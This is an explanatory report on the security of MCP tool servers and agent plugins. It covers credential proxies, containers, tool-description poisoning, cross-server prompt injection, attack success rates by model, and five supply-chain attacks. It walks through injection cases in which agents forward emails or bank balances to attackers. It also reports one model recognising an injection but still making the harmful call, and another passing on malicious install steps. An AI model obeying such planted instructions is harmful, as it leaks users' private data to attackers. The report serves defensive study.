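People are also bad at spotting hostile instructions that look routine. *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an experiment in which 15 people each checked three README files for anything unusual. None of them found the malicious step, and in 40% of the reviews they commented only on things like grammar and wording. AI agents given such files sent out sensitive data in up to 85% of tests. The experiment was small, and reviewers may do better with code changes, where a new network request stands out more than it does in documentation.

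Running builds and tests inside the sandbox reduces this reliance on review. If Ana had run `npm test` there, the planted command would have had no more access than the package that wrote it.

### Three ways to supply a key

Many tool servers can't work without a credential, so the user has to decide how to provide it.

| Method | What the code can steal | What the code can misuse while it runs |
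|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key in an environment variable | A key that works anywhere until someone revokes it | Everything the key permits |
| Short-lived, narrow token | A token that works for a limited time and purpose | Everything the token permits |
| Credential proxy | Nothing useful | Everything the real key and the proxy's rules permit |

Passing a credential in an environment variable is the simplest method and the riskiest, because even a malicious package unrelated to the service can usually read it.

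A short-lived token limits what an attacker gains by stealing it. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's store for secrets, and gives each virtual machine a session token with fewer permissions. Anthropic can revoke this token without signing the user out elsewhere. An attacker who acts quickly can still use a stolen token before it expires.

A credential proxy keeps the secret out of the sandbox altogether. Nono, an open-source sandbox that uses Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on a Mac, combines a proxy with permissions for each tool call. Suppose Ana's agent uses a tool to look up a bug in an online issue tracker. Going by the description in Help Net Security's *Nono*, the request would travel like this:

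1. Ana's real key stays in her keychain. The tool receives a "phantom" credential, a stand-in with no value of its own.
2. The tool writes its request as usual, with the stand-in where the key would go.
3. Nono routes the request to a trusted proxy outside the sandbox.
4. The proxy fetches the real key and adds it only to the request for the approved issue tracker.
5. The tracker sends back the bug report. When the tool call ends, so does the tool's authority to make requests.

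If a malicious tool sent the stand-in to an attacker, the attacker couldn't use it. A proxy like this would also have weakened Forever's attack on Claude Code. It would have added the real token only to requests for Anthropic's address, so the redirected requests would have carried only the stand-in. The attacker's server could still have impersonated the model and sent the agent commands to run.

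### Using a key without seeing it

The same malicious tool could send the issue tracker a request to delete every bug report, and the proxy would add Ana's key to that request too. Vercel's *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* explains that a proxy prevents code from copying a secret out but doesn't prevent misuse while the code runs. Nono shortens the period for misuse to a single tool call, though one call may be enough to delete something important.

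The misuse can outlast the session if the account has broad permissions. A tool that can create access keys through the service could request a new one and read it in the reply. Ana's original key would still be safe, but the attacker would have a working key of their own. A key behind a proxy therefore needs narrow permissions as much as a key in an environment variable does.

Docker Sandboxes adds API keys through its proxy and keeps SSH keys on the host. By default, however, it forwards the user's SSH agent, a program that proves the user's identity on request. Any process in the sandbox can use the agent to log in to remote servers or sign data. A malicious package couldn't copy Ana's SSH key, but it could use the key to change her code on a remote server if the network rules allowed the connection. Users who don't need SSH in the sandbox can turn forwarding off.

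Claude Duet has a harder problem because it acts on the user's accounts. A separate service adds sign-in tokens to requests for connected apps. When a website needs a password, the user types it into a form in the Claude app, which encrypts it and sends it directly to a browser in the cloud. The agent can click and type in that browser but can't read its cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in.

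The agent can still do a lot of damage in a signed-in browser without reading a cookie, so Duet also restricts what the agent can do there. It asks the user before sending potentially sensitive messages or deleting information, and asks every time before making a payment. It refuses to trade securities or move money between bank accounts, even if the user approves. An automated check outside the model doing the task compares each action with what the user wanted, and another looks for sensitive information in outgoing messages. Anthropic acknowledges that the check on messages can miss things.

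## Can a confined tool server still do harm through the model?

A tool server with no access to files, the network or credentials can still do harm, because it sends text to a model that can use other servers' tools. A container can't block this text without making the server useless. The model needs the server's tool descriptions to choose a tool and the tool's results to answer the user, so the host application adds both to the model's context, the text that the model works from.

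Whether such an attack succeeds depends mostly on the model. In a July 2026 test, fewer than one attack in 200 succeeded against the most resistant model, while about half succeeded against the least resistant.

### Two servers in working containers

Suppose Ana installs a weather server that answers from a table of climate averages stored in its container image. The container has no mounts, keys or network access. She also uses an uncompromised mail server, which holds a token for her account and can contact only her mail provider.

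The weather server's author has added an instruction to the description of its `get_climate` tool. It states that good advice depends on the user's travel plans, so the agent must first find the latest booking email and forward it to `trips@example.net`.

| Step | What happens | Why the containers allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The host application starts both servers | Each container applies the limits that Ana chose |
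| 2 | The weather server returns its list of tools, including the poisoned description | The list travels through standard output, which every local server needs |
| 3 | The host application gives both servers' lists to the model | This happens outside both containers |
| 4 | Ana asks how warm Lisbon is in May, and the model has the mail server search for bookings | The mail server contacts only the approved mail provider |
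| 5 | The model has the mail server forward a booking to `trips@example.net` | The request goes to the same provider with a valid token |
| 6 | The model calls `get_climate` and tells Ana the average temperature | The weather server reads its own table and returns a line of text |

Both containers work as configured at every step. Stricter limits on the weather server would change nothing, because it never handles the email. The attacker could also have put the instruction in the tool's result. The host application could block that by accepting only a number from `get_climate`, but tool descriptions must still contain text, and many useful servers return documents or messages.

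The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a cross-server attack in the code editor Cursor (*MCP Security Notification*, 2025), using an honest mail server and a malicious server that offered to add numbers. The adding tool's description included a claim that all emails had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. Cursor's agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named someone else. The attack works even if the agent never calls the malicious tool, so a log of tool calls may show only the honest server. Shen and colleagues describe a subtler version in which the agent adds a `bcc` recipient, so the email still reaches the right person.

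Croce and South (2025), in *Trivial Trojans*, used a weather server to steal a real bank balance. They built it by adding fewer than 25 lines to a sample server from MCP's documentation, then connected it to Claude Desktop alongside a server for the bank Monzo. A prompt template from the weather server presented the balance as useful for budget-conscious weather advice. The agent fetched the balance and passed it to another of the weather server's tools, which posted it to a public website.

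A container with a strict allowlist would have blocked that upload, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent from fetching the balance. If the user had also connected a mail server, the template could have included an instruction to email the balance instead.

### What the experiments measured

Zhao and colleagues built a malicious server for each of their twelve attack categories and tested most of them in three host applications with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4. They ran each attack 15 times for each combination of host and model, starting a new conversation each time. Attacks through tool results succeeded every time, and poisoned tool descriptions succeeded in 89.3% of trials on average.

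The 100% result may partly reflect an easy goal. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to every model relaying malicious content to the user, which is less demanding than making a model call another server's tool. They also tested each malicious server individually, so the results don't measure cross-server attacks.

The host application made a large difference in one case. GPT-4o followed the poisoned description every time in fast-agent, an open-source host, and never in Cursor. When the researchers gave fast-agent Cursor's system prompt (the standing instructions for the model), the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%.

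Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested a malicious server alongside an honest one. The honest server could read files, write files and make web requests, and a shared folder held a fake secret. The tests combined 45 attack scenarios with 18 models and 12 setups (11 agent frameworks and OpenAI's plain API). The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict.

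| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The choice of framework mattered much less. Nine of the 12 setups had success rates between 23% and 26%, and no setup checked tool descriptions for hostile instructions. One framework, smolagents, can run an agent's code in Docker, but the poisoned descriptions reach the model wherever the code runs.

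In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

The 2,113 successful attacks took different routes, and containers would have affected them differently:

- **Through the honest server (742).** The agent contacted the attacker's test address with the honest server's web tools, and 255 of these requests carried the secret. Confining the malicious server would have made no difference. An allowlist on the honest server would have blocked the requests, because nobody had approved that address.
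- **Through the malicious server (1,067).** The agent put the attacker's address in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call and sent nothing. In a container with no network, a real malicious server would have had to return any data to the model and try to get it sent another way.
- **Without contacting the attacker (304).** In nearly all of these, the agent read the planted file but sent nothing.

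Strict limits on both servers would therefore have prevented many of these thefts, but they would not have helped in Ana's case, because her mail server must be able to send email.

Overt attacks of this kind seem to be rare among published servers. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, searched the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry for known patterns of tool poisoning and found none. The search could have missed disguised instructions, and it couldn't detect text that a server fetches or generates while running.

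### How well models resist a persistent attacker

Shaikh and Montaruli tested every model on the same 45 scenarios, whereas a real attacker can keep changing the wording until an attack works. They based the scenarios on published techniques, so some models may have seen similar attacks in training.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a benchmark that allows repeated attempts. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat report figures for two earlier models.

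| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.7, Gray Swan benchmark | About 0.1% | 5% to 6% after 100 |

The two Gray Swan results may come from different versions of the test, so they don't measure progress exactly. The results for Opus 4.6 show how much the setting matters. Even with extra safeguards, attacks in the screen-control setting succeeded 57.1% of the time after 200 attempts.

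According to Anthropic, the newer model Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. However, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and criticises Anthropic for reporting this beneath a reassuring headline. The two findings are compatible because a model can improve on one test and get worse on another.

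A low success rate is less reassuring for a popular extension, because its description enters the model's context in every session. If 10,000 people each started one session with a poisoned server, a success rate of 0.1% would still give the attacker about ten victims.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", considers this a particular danger of MCP because the protocol encourages people to mix tools from different sources.

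The three parts don't have to come from the same server:

| Server | Private data | Untrusted content | A way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document server with no network | Yes | Only if outsiders wrote some of the documents | No |
| Malicious weather server with no files or network | No | Yes | No |
| Server that posts to a public forum | No | No | Yes |
| All three connected to one agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

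A reviewer who checked these servers one at a time could reasonably approve the document and forum servers, and might consider the weather server the safest of all. The danger appears only when one model can use all three. Adding a server can therefore make an existing set unsafe even if the older servers haven't changed, so users need to recheck the whole set each time they add one.

A container can stop a server from reading private data or sending data out, but it can't make the server's text trustworthy. Every third-party server should therefore count as a source of untrusted content, and safety depends on keeping either private data or outgoing channels away from any agent that uses one.

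Some non-malicious servers have all three parts by themselves. A mail server can read private messages, receive text from anyone and send replies. Willison's example is GitHub's official server, which could read public bug reports, open private projects and publish the results in a proposed code change.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) divides this type of attack into three steps, which are taking in hostile text, collecting private data and disclosing that data. It reports that 27.2% of MCP servers have at least one tool that an attacker could use for one of these steps, and that nearly every category of server included tools for all three.

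The trifecta describes theft, but some attacks don't require all three of its elements. The time server that redirected cryptocurrency transfers in the AgentBound tests needed no private data. An attacker who wants to delete files or spend money needs only a way to influence the model and a tool that can do it.

### Defences outside the container

A host application can check what enters the model's context, restrict what the model does next, or keep risky tools apart, but users can't assume that these protections are in place. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about these weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of an MCP software kit replied that host applications should review tool calls, while Microsoft said it tells users in its framework's documentation to treat tool servers as trusted.

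Claude Code and Cowork route tool calls through proxies that can inspect a result before the model reads it. Anthropic says a small, fast model can do this inspection. It has to happen live, because a log written after a theft would show only an authorised call.

The main weakness of scanners is that attackers can reword their instructions. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner for tool descriptions caught 20 of their 45 scenarios. It missed instructions that were in other languages, phrased as company policy, or delivered in tool results. It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they named another tool. Scanners that use a language model can recognise more varied wording, but the one Zhao and colleagues tested caught only four of ten servers with poisoned descriptions and two of ten with poisoned results. Willison objects to products that advertise catching 95% of attacks,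 because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

**Freezing approved descriptions.** The host application can store a fingerprint of each tool's description and input schema when the user approves it, and ask for approval again if either changes. Invariant Labs recommends this against rug pulls, in which a server changes a tool's description after approval. It gives no protection if the first version was malicious, and it can't cover the tool's results, which are supposed to change. Legitimate updates would also trigger warnings, perhaps often. Kraishan found that 51% of registry servers with more than one version had changed their advertised description, packages or addresses.

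**Separating sessions by sensitivity.** Ana could use her mail and document servers in one session and unfamiliar servers in another, with different tools available in each. This is probably the strongest of these defences, because it works even if the attacker's text completely misleads the model. Croce and South propose a similar feature for MCP that would let users mark a server as sensitive and restrict how it works with other servers.

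The drawback of separate sessions is that some useful tasks need both kinds of tool, such as planning a trip from booking emails and live weather. Separation also fails if text passes between the sessions, for example through a shared memory, a shared folder or Ana's own copying and pasting. A mail server remains risky even by itself, because strangers can write to it.

A host application could limit which tools may run after others. For example, it could refuse to send an email after the agent has read a private document, or refuse a web request during a task that only involves local files. A more precise version tracks sensitive data and blocks it from reaching certain tools. *MCPHunt* (2026) tested such a guard in a small pilot with one model, using ordinary tasks with no attacker present. The guard reduced how often data crossed between servers, without a clear loss in completed tasks.

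Simple rules block a lot of legitimate work, such as answering an email with information from a document. Tracking secrets precisely is difficult because a model can summarise, translate or encode them, and the new text may no longer match the original. The MCPHunt pilot also doesn't show how well the guard would withstand someone trying to defeat it.

The host application can ask the user for approval before the agent sends a message, spends money or deletes something. In Ana's case, a prompt that showed `trips@example.net` and the attached booking would give her a chance to stop the theft. But in another of Invariant Labs' experiments, Cursor's approval window hid part of the input, so the user couldn't see that it included an SSH key. Claude Desktop asked for approval at every step of the bank attack, and the attack relied on the user finding each request plausible. More prompts can make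 this worse, since people pay less attention as the number grows. Approval works best when it is limited to a few serious actions and shows the recipient and the data in full.

### Remote servers that change after approval

A user can pin a local server to one image so that its code stays the same, but a remote server's operator can replace its code at any time without changing anything on the user's computer. The remote server might return ordinary forecasts for months and then begin adding instructions to its results. Freezing the tool descriptions wouldn't reveal this, because they might not change.

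A local container doesn't confine a remote server, because the server's code runs under the kernel of another machine, which the server's operator controls. Some users run the program that connects to the server, such as `mcp-remote`, in a container. This limits the damage if a malicious server exploits a flaw in that program, but the program still sends requests to the server and passes the replies to the model.

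Even the server's location can change. Of the 8,900 servers in the registry with more than one version, 370 had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine, but neither the registry nor an ordinary client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so nobody can use it to check whether a server's tools have changed.

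Kraishan recommends that clients remember the approved host and warn the user if it changes. This would catch a move to a new address but not a change in the server's behaviour at the same address. Anthropic continually reviews the remote servers in its directory, and advises users to treat all others as untrusted and try them with fake data first. Such a trial can expose a server that misbehaves from the start, but not one that misbehaves only after the user gives it real data.

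## Which recorded attacks would containment have stopped?

Five recorded attacks suggest that containment helps most against malware that gathers credentials from all over a computer. It helps less against code running inside the agent's own process, and hardly at all against a tool server that abuses the one service it was given access to.

The attacks took place between September 2025 and November 2026. For each one, it is useful to ask what three setups would have changed:

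- An *isolated container* holds only the extension and the keys it needs. It has no mounts, but it keeps Docker's usual open route to the internet.
- A *container with an allowlist* is the same, except that the extension can contact only approved domains and can't get around the check.
- An *agent sandbox* is one container or virtual machine around the agent and everything it starts, including tool servers. It shares one project folder, contains the agent's own keys and has an open network.

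The judgements about these setups are inferences from how researchers say each attack worked, not test results. They assume that the attacker cannot break out of the container.

### postmark-mcp: a hidden recipient on every email

The email service Postmark maintains an official tool server with public code. An independent developer copied the code and published it as `postmark-mcp` on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The first 15 versions did only what the developer advertised. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that version 1.0.16 had added one line that put the developer's address in the `bcc` field of every outgoing email. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, gives the same version and method.

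The line ran whenever an agent sent an email through the server. It didn't search the computer for anything. The stolen copy left through Postmark's own service, along with the email the user meant to send.

Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were sending the developer between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) reports only 1,643 downloads in total, so downloads can't have continued at that rate for much more than a week. Downloads also include repeat installations and automated scanners, so the real number of victims could be far lower.

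None of the three setups would have prevented this theft. The server needed no host files, and any working configuration had to let it connect to Postmark with a valid key. A container would only have limited the harm from other code the developer could have added, such as code to steal SSH keys. A proxy that inspects requests could have refused those with unexpected recipients, but only if it had a rule for Postmark.

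Pinning the package to version 1.0.15 would have protected its users. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but copies already installed kept working, as would any container image containing version 1.0.16.

### dforge-mcp: a remote shell in a properly signed release

For 105 minutes on September 9, 2026, an attacker used the account of a maintainer of `dforge-mcp`, a legitimate tool server on npm. The first malicious release broke the package's installation. The second, version 0.2.21, worked and remained the latest release for almost 36 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of a report by the security company CloudSEK.

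The attacker could already change the project's main branch. CloudSEK suspects that malware on a developer's machine had provided that access, but couldn't confirm it. The attacker edited the release process so that any change to the branch would automatically publish a new version. GitHub's build service then produced the package with valid provenance (a signed record of where software was built). The record was accurate and included the attacker's commit, so a user who checked it would have found nothing wrong.

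The malicious code was a single line in a 99 KB file. It ran when a host application launched the server, not when the user installed it. The line started a loader, which CloudSEK named GHAPPIER, and a chain of four stages that ended in a remote shell. The shell let the attacker type any command and search whatever the user's account could reach. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attack compromised any organisation.

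In an isolated container, the attacker would still have got a shell, but without access to the user's files. They could have stolen the server's own key, explored the local network or looked for a kernel flaw. An open network is more dangerous in this kind of attack than with malware that follows a fixed list, because a person typing commands can adapt to what they find.

An allowlist of approved sites would probably have stopped the attack. Unless the attacker had used an approved site, the loader couldn't have fetched its later stages and the shell couldn't have connected to the attacker. The loader also waited until launch, when a firewall such as AgentBox's would already have been in place.

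An agent sandbox would have protected the rest of the computer, but the attacker's shell would have run inside the sandbox, with access to the project and the agent's keys. The attacker could also have changed a build file in the project that the user might later run outside the sandbox.

### MIOU: malware before the first tool call

In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported two malicious tool servers on GitHub. They posed as helpers for traders on the crypto exchanges Lighter and Aster, and offered to check a wallet's trading volume and points toward token giveaways. Apiiro calls the operation behind them MIOU.

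A victim had to copy one of the fake MCP servers from GitHub and add it to an agent such as Claude or Cursor. In Apiiro's test on Windows, the server started a hidden task as soon as the agent launched it. About 18 seconds later, it fetched an encrypted program and loaded it into memory, according to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026). This happened before any tool call, so an approval prompt for a tool would have come too late.

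The malware had two parts. The first, Beretta, was a stealer for which Apiiro found no earlier report. It looked for data from about 200 browsers, crypto wallets and other applications. It sent the data to a fixed IP address, with a domain name as a fallback, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026). The second part was a clipboard hijacker. When the user copied a crypto address, the hijacker replaced it with one of 23 belonging to the attackers.

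Those 23 addresses had received about $49,900 since February. MIOU also spread through dozens of other repositories, such as fake trading bots, so this total doesn't measure the harm done by the two tool servers. It also leaves out anything the attackers took with stolen keys. Apiiro published no victim count.

An isolated container would probably have stopped both parts of the malware, because the browsers, wallets and clipboard would all have been outside it. The program was also built for Windows, so it probably wouldn't have started in a Linux container, but defenders can't rely on that because the attackers could add a Linux version.

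An allowlist could also have blocked the download, depending on its design. The servers fetched the program through Cloudflare, a network that carries traffic for many unrelated websites. In 29 of MIOU's 36 live repositories, the code could also fall back to Cloudflare's IP addresses. If the exchange's real service shared one of those addresses, AgentBox's firewall might have let the download through, while a proxy that checks domain names should have refused it.

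Once the malware was installed, network limits alone would also have been a poor substitute for a container. The clipboard hijacker has the attackers' payment addresses built in, so it can keep redirecting payments without its own network connection.

An agent sandbox would probably have worked about as well as the isolated container, but only if it covered tool servers, which several leading products start outside the sandbox.

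### MemTensor: a stealer inside the agent

MemTensor makes MemOS, an open-source memory system for AI agents. One of its packages is a plugin for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs through a central process called the gateway. On September 23, 2026, Zanki (2026) reported in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* that attackers had modified both this plugin and MemOS's Python package to include a program that steals developers' secrets.

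The program, `sckit`, ran when the OpenClaw gateway started and again each time the agent recalled a memory in response to a prompt. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* lists SSH keys and credentials for Amazon's cloud, GitHub, Slack and the payment service Stripe among its targets. `sckit` communicated with a single outside domain. The plugin also exposed users' prompts to the attacker and, according to ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), passed the host's environment to `sckit`.

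Researchers at the security company Socket inferred that the program could have used stolen registry tokens to infect more packages, because it contained text about packaging and publishing software. They didn't report seeing it spread that way.

Neither of the two container setups applies to this plugin, because it runs inside OpenClaw.

An agent sandbox would have kept `sckit` from reading the SSH keys and cloud credentials in the user's home folder. But `sckit` had versions for Windows, Mac and Linux, so it could still have run inside the sandbox and taken the prompts and the agent's own credentials, perhaps including a Slack token the agent used to post messages.

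An allowlist around the whole agent would have blocked the reported domain. But an agent that works with many services needs a long allowlist, and a modified stealer could have sent the data to an attacker's account on an allowed service. A credential proxy would have left fewer real keys to steal, although it wouldn't have hidden the prompts.

Moving the memory system into a separate process with its own container would protect the agent's keys but not the prompts, which a memory system has to receive to work. The infected Python package was easier to confine. It started the same malware when a program imported it, and that program could have run in an isolated container with few credentials.

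### agent-framework: a hook at every Python start

Developers install Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. On November 17, 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of the official `agent-framework` package. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, a report by the security company Wiz, dates the first to 20:35 UTC and the second to 21:08 (Read, 2026).

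Each version added a file ending in `.pth` to the folder where Python keeps installed packages. Python processes such files whenever it starts, so the stealer ran even if a program never used the framework. The framework still worked normally.

The stealer collected environment variables whose names contained words such as `TOKEN` or `AZURE`. It also read the environments of up to 300 other processes, `.env` files, and credential files for tools such as Git and Docker. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* reports that the stealer sent everything in one request to webhook.site, a public service that receives web requests. The stealer labelled the request as telemetry, according to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*.

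The code also requested new access tokens from cloud services. Socket's *Microsoft’s agent-framework PyPI package Compromised with Credential Stealer* (2026) lists Azure and automated build systems among the targets. Researchers haven't confirmed that any service issued a token.

PyPI blocked the first malicious version after 31 minutes and the second after about eight. The package gets nearly 200,000 downloads a month, but few of those could have been malicious. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimates about 150, based on an average of 287 downloads an hour. That roughly matches the first version alone, and including the second raises the total to about 190. Both estimates assume that everyone who downloaded the package in those minutes got the newest version, but people with a pinned version would not have.

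An isolated container would have hidden the credential files and other processes' environment variables from the stealer, but not the keys given to the program inside. On a rented cloud machine, the stealer might also have reached the provider's metadata service and obtained a new token for the customer's account.

An allowlist would have blocked the upload, unless a developer had approved webhook.site, which people use to test their software. It could also have blocked access to the metadata service. Eric Paulsen of Coder, quoted by Help Net Security, recommends combining blocked connections with disposable build environments and credentials that expire within an hour. Short-lived credentials would have helped least here, because the stealer sent its data as soon as Python started.

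An agent sandbox would have protected credentials elsewhere on the computer, but not those in the project or the agent's environment. It could also have let the hook escape through the shared folder. Developers often keep a project's Python packages inside the project. If Ana's agent installed `agent-framework` there and she later started the project's copy of Python in her own terminal, the stealer would run with all her permissions.

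Deleting a container with no mounts would have removed the hook, but any stolen keys would have remained valid. ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that Microsoft told affected developers to rebuild their environments and replace every exposed key. Microsoft also closed the project's source repository and, at the end of November, couldn't say when it would reopen.

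### The five attacks compared

Every entry in this table is an inference.

| Attack | Isolated container | Container with an allowlist | Agent sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | No effect on the theft | No effect on the theft | No effect on the theft |
| dforge-mcp | Attacker gets a shell, but no user files | Probably stopped | Attacker gets a shell beside the project and the agent's keys |
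| MIOU | Probably stopped | Probably stopped, with the download blocked too | Probably stopped, if tool servers run inside |
| MemTensor plugin | Not possible for this plugin | Not possible for this plugin | Home folder protected, agent's keys and prompts exposed |
| agent-framework | Most stored keys protected, new cloud tokens possible | Probably stopped | Home folder protected, project's and agent's keys exposed |

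As in the AgentBound tests, the results depend mainly on whether the attacker wanted more access than the extension needed for its legitimate work. Containment does worst when the attacker needs nothing extra, but it can still limit the damage to what the extension's normal access allows. The Postmark server stole only emails sent through it, while Beretta could take the contents of a whole browser profile. A container can't stop the Postmark server from stealing those emails, but it can keep the server from also taking a browser profile. Stolen emails can still lead to much larger losses if they contain passwords or password-reset links.

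The allowlist helps most when the container still holds something worth stealing. It would have made little difference against MIOU, because the isolated container already kept the browsers and wallets out of reach. Against dforge-mcp, it would have made the launch fail, when otherwise the attacker would have had a working shell on the user's network.

The agent sandbox does worse than a separate container against dforge-mcp and agent-framework, but it is the only one of the three that covers the MemTensor plugin. A user with both plugins and tool servers would need the agent sandbox, preferably with separate containers inside it.

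Users can't safely reserve containers for servers that look unfamiliar, because harmful ones can look trustworthy. The Microsoft package was official, and `dforge-mcp` had valid provenance. MIOU's operators faked popularity. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 looked like part of a batch of fake accounts. A MIOU repository came first in 18 of 54 test searches on GitHub.

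### What the five cases leave out

Five cases are too few to give a success rate for containers, especially since they include only attacks that somebody noticed. Registry scanners found the Microsoft compromise within about half an hour. CloudSEK published its report on `dforge-mcp` 11 days after the attack, and no public vulnerability database had listed it by then. When Apiiro described MIOU in November, it had been running since at least April. An attack that steals a few keys from a small number of people may never be reported.

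VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) hints at how many cases might be missing. Its preliminary automated audit flagged nearly 8% of the repositories, roughly 1,400, as possibly malicious. But the audit also found serious flaws in code with no sign of bad intent, and a scanner's flag does not confirm an attack.

All five cases used malicious code, and none relied on hostile text to steer the model. Attackers may still find code easier, which would fit with Kraishan finding no known tool-poisoning patterns in the public registry. The absence of text-based cases may also reflect what security companies look for, since a new network connection in a package is easier to spot than a misleading sentence in a tool's description. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that malicious skills can bypass technical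 limits by giving the model instructions and using the agent's own access.

Remote servers are missing too. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes an attack on one that the German web host Mittwald offered so that customers could manage their hosting accounts through agents. The attacker exploited a flaw in the server, read customers' session tokens and compromised 56 customer projects. A container on a customer's computer could not have stopped or limited the attack, but narrower permissions for each token might have reduced the damage.

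In some attacks, the victim runs the malware before any sandbox is involved. Island, a security company, found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories in an operation it calls FakeGit, and more than 800 of them posed as skills or tool servers. The whole operation recorded over 14 million downloads, but that total doesn't measure victims or downloads by people looking for agent extensions.

Island's researchers also asked agents to find new extensions. In one run, Claude Code recommended a legitimate skill but also passed on installation steps from a malicious repository. The steps involved downloading a Windows program and clicking past a security warning, as Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) reports. If users follow such steps on their own computers, a sandbox around the agent can't protect them. In other runs, Claude Code examined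 the same repository more closely and refused to recommend it. An earlier attack distributed the same malware family through a copy of a tool server for Oura health rings, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Fake plugins for Claude Code pose the same risk. The security company AIR found 487 GitHub repositories with copies that installed password-stealing malware on Windows. One plugin launched its malware with administrator rights in a hidden window. Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* reports that a directory of skills still listed one of the fakes in late November, with passing results from three security scans. Sandboxing only Claude Code's shell commands might not have contained these plugins, because some plugin code runs outside that sandbox.

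### How attackers may adapt

If containers become common, attackers will have more reason to plan for them. Some malware already uses methods that would work against a badly configured container.

In May 2026 a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud spread through packages from several software projects, including TanStack and the AI company Mistral. It sent stolen data through the infrastructure of Session, a private messaging service that companies are unlikely to block. If that failed, it used stolen GitHub tokens to save the data in repositories the attackers controlled, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). A strict allowlist would normally block the traffic to Session. The GitHub route could still work from inside many coding agents' sandboxes, because developers often have to approve GitHub.

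A payload related to the `dforge-mcp` attack read its settings from an Ethereum transaction that cost about 20 cents. Defenders had no domain to shut down, so a list of known malicious domains would have been little use. An allowlist would also fail if the server legitimately needed access to Ethereum, as some crypto tools do.

The worm also added hooks to Claude Code and Visual Studio Code so it would run again whenever either program started. Datadog Security Labs describes malware that does this by changing `.vscode/tasks.json` and `.claude/settings.json`. Code in a container could change the user's copies of these files only through a writable mount, which the isolated container doesn't have.

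Malware can also avoid harmful actions when it detects a test. The loader for Beretta already derives its decryption key from checks for debugging tools, which makes it harder to analyse. Malware that checked for a container in a similar way would do no direct harm inside one. But Island advises companies to try new extensions in a sandbox first, and a user who sees a clean result might then run the server outside the sandbox, so the limits need to stay in place after the trial.

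The hardest adaptation to stop would be for attackers to copy the method of `postmark-mcp` and steal only through the service the extension needs. They would have to write code for each service and would get only the data it handles, whereas Beretta can search about 200 applications with one program. The attack could still be well worth the effort against a server that handles email, payments or private source code.
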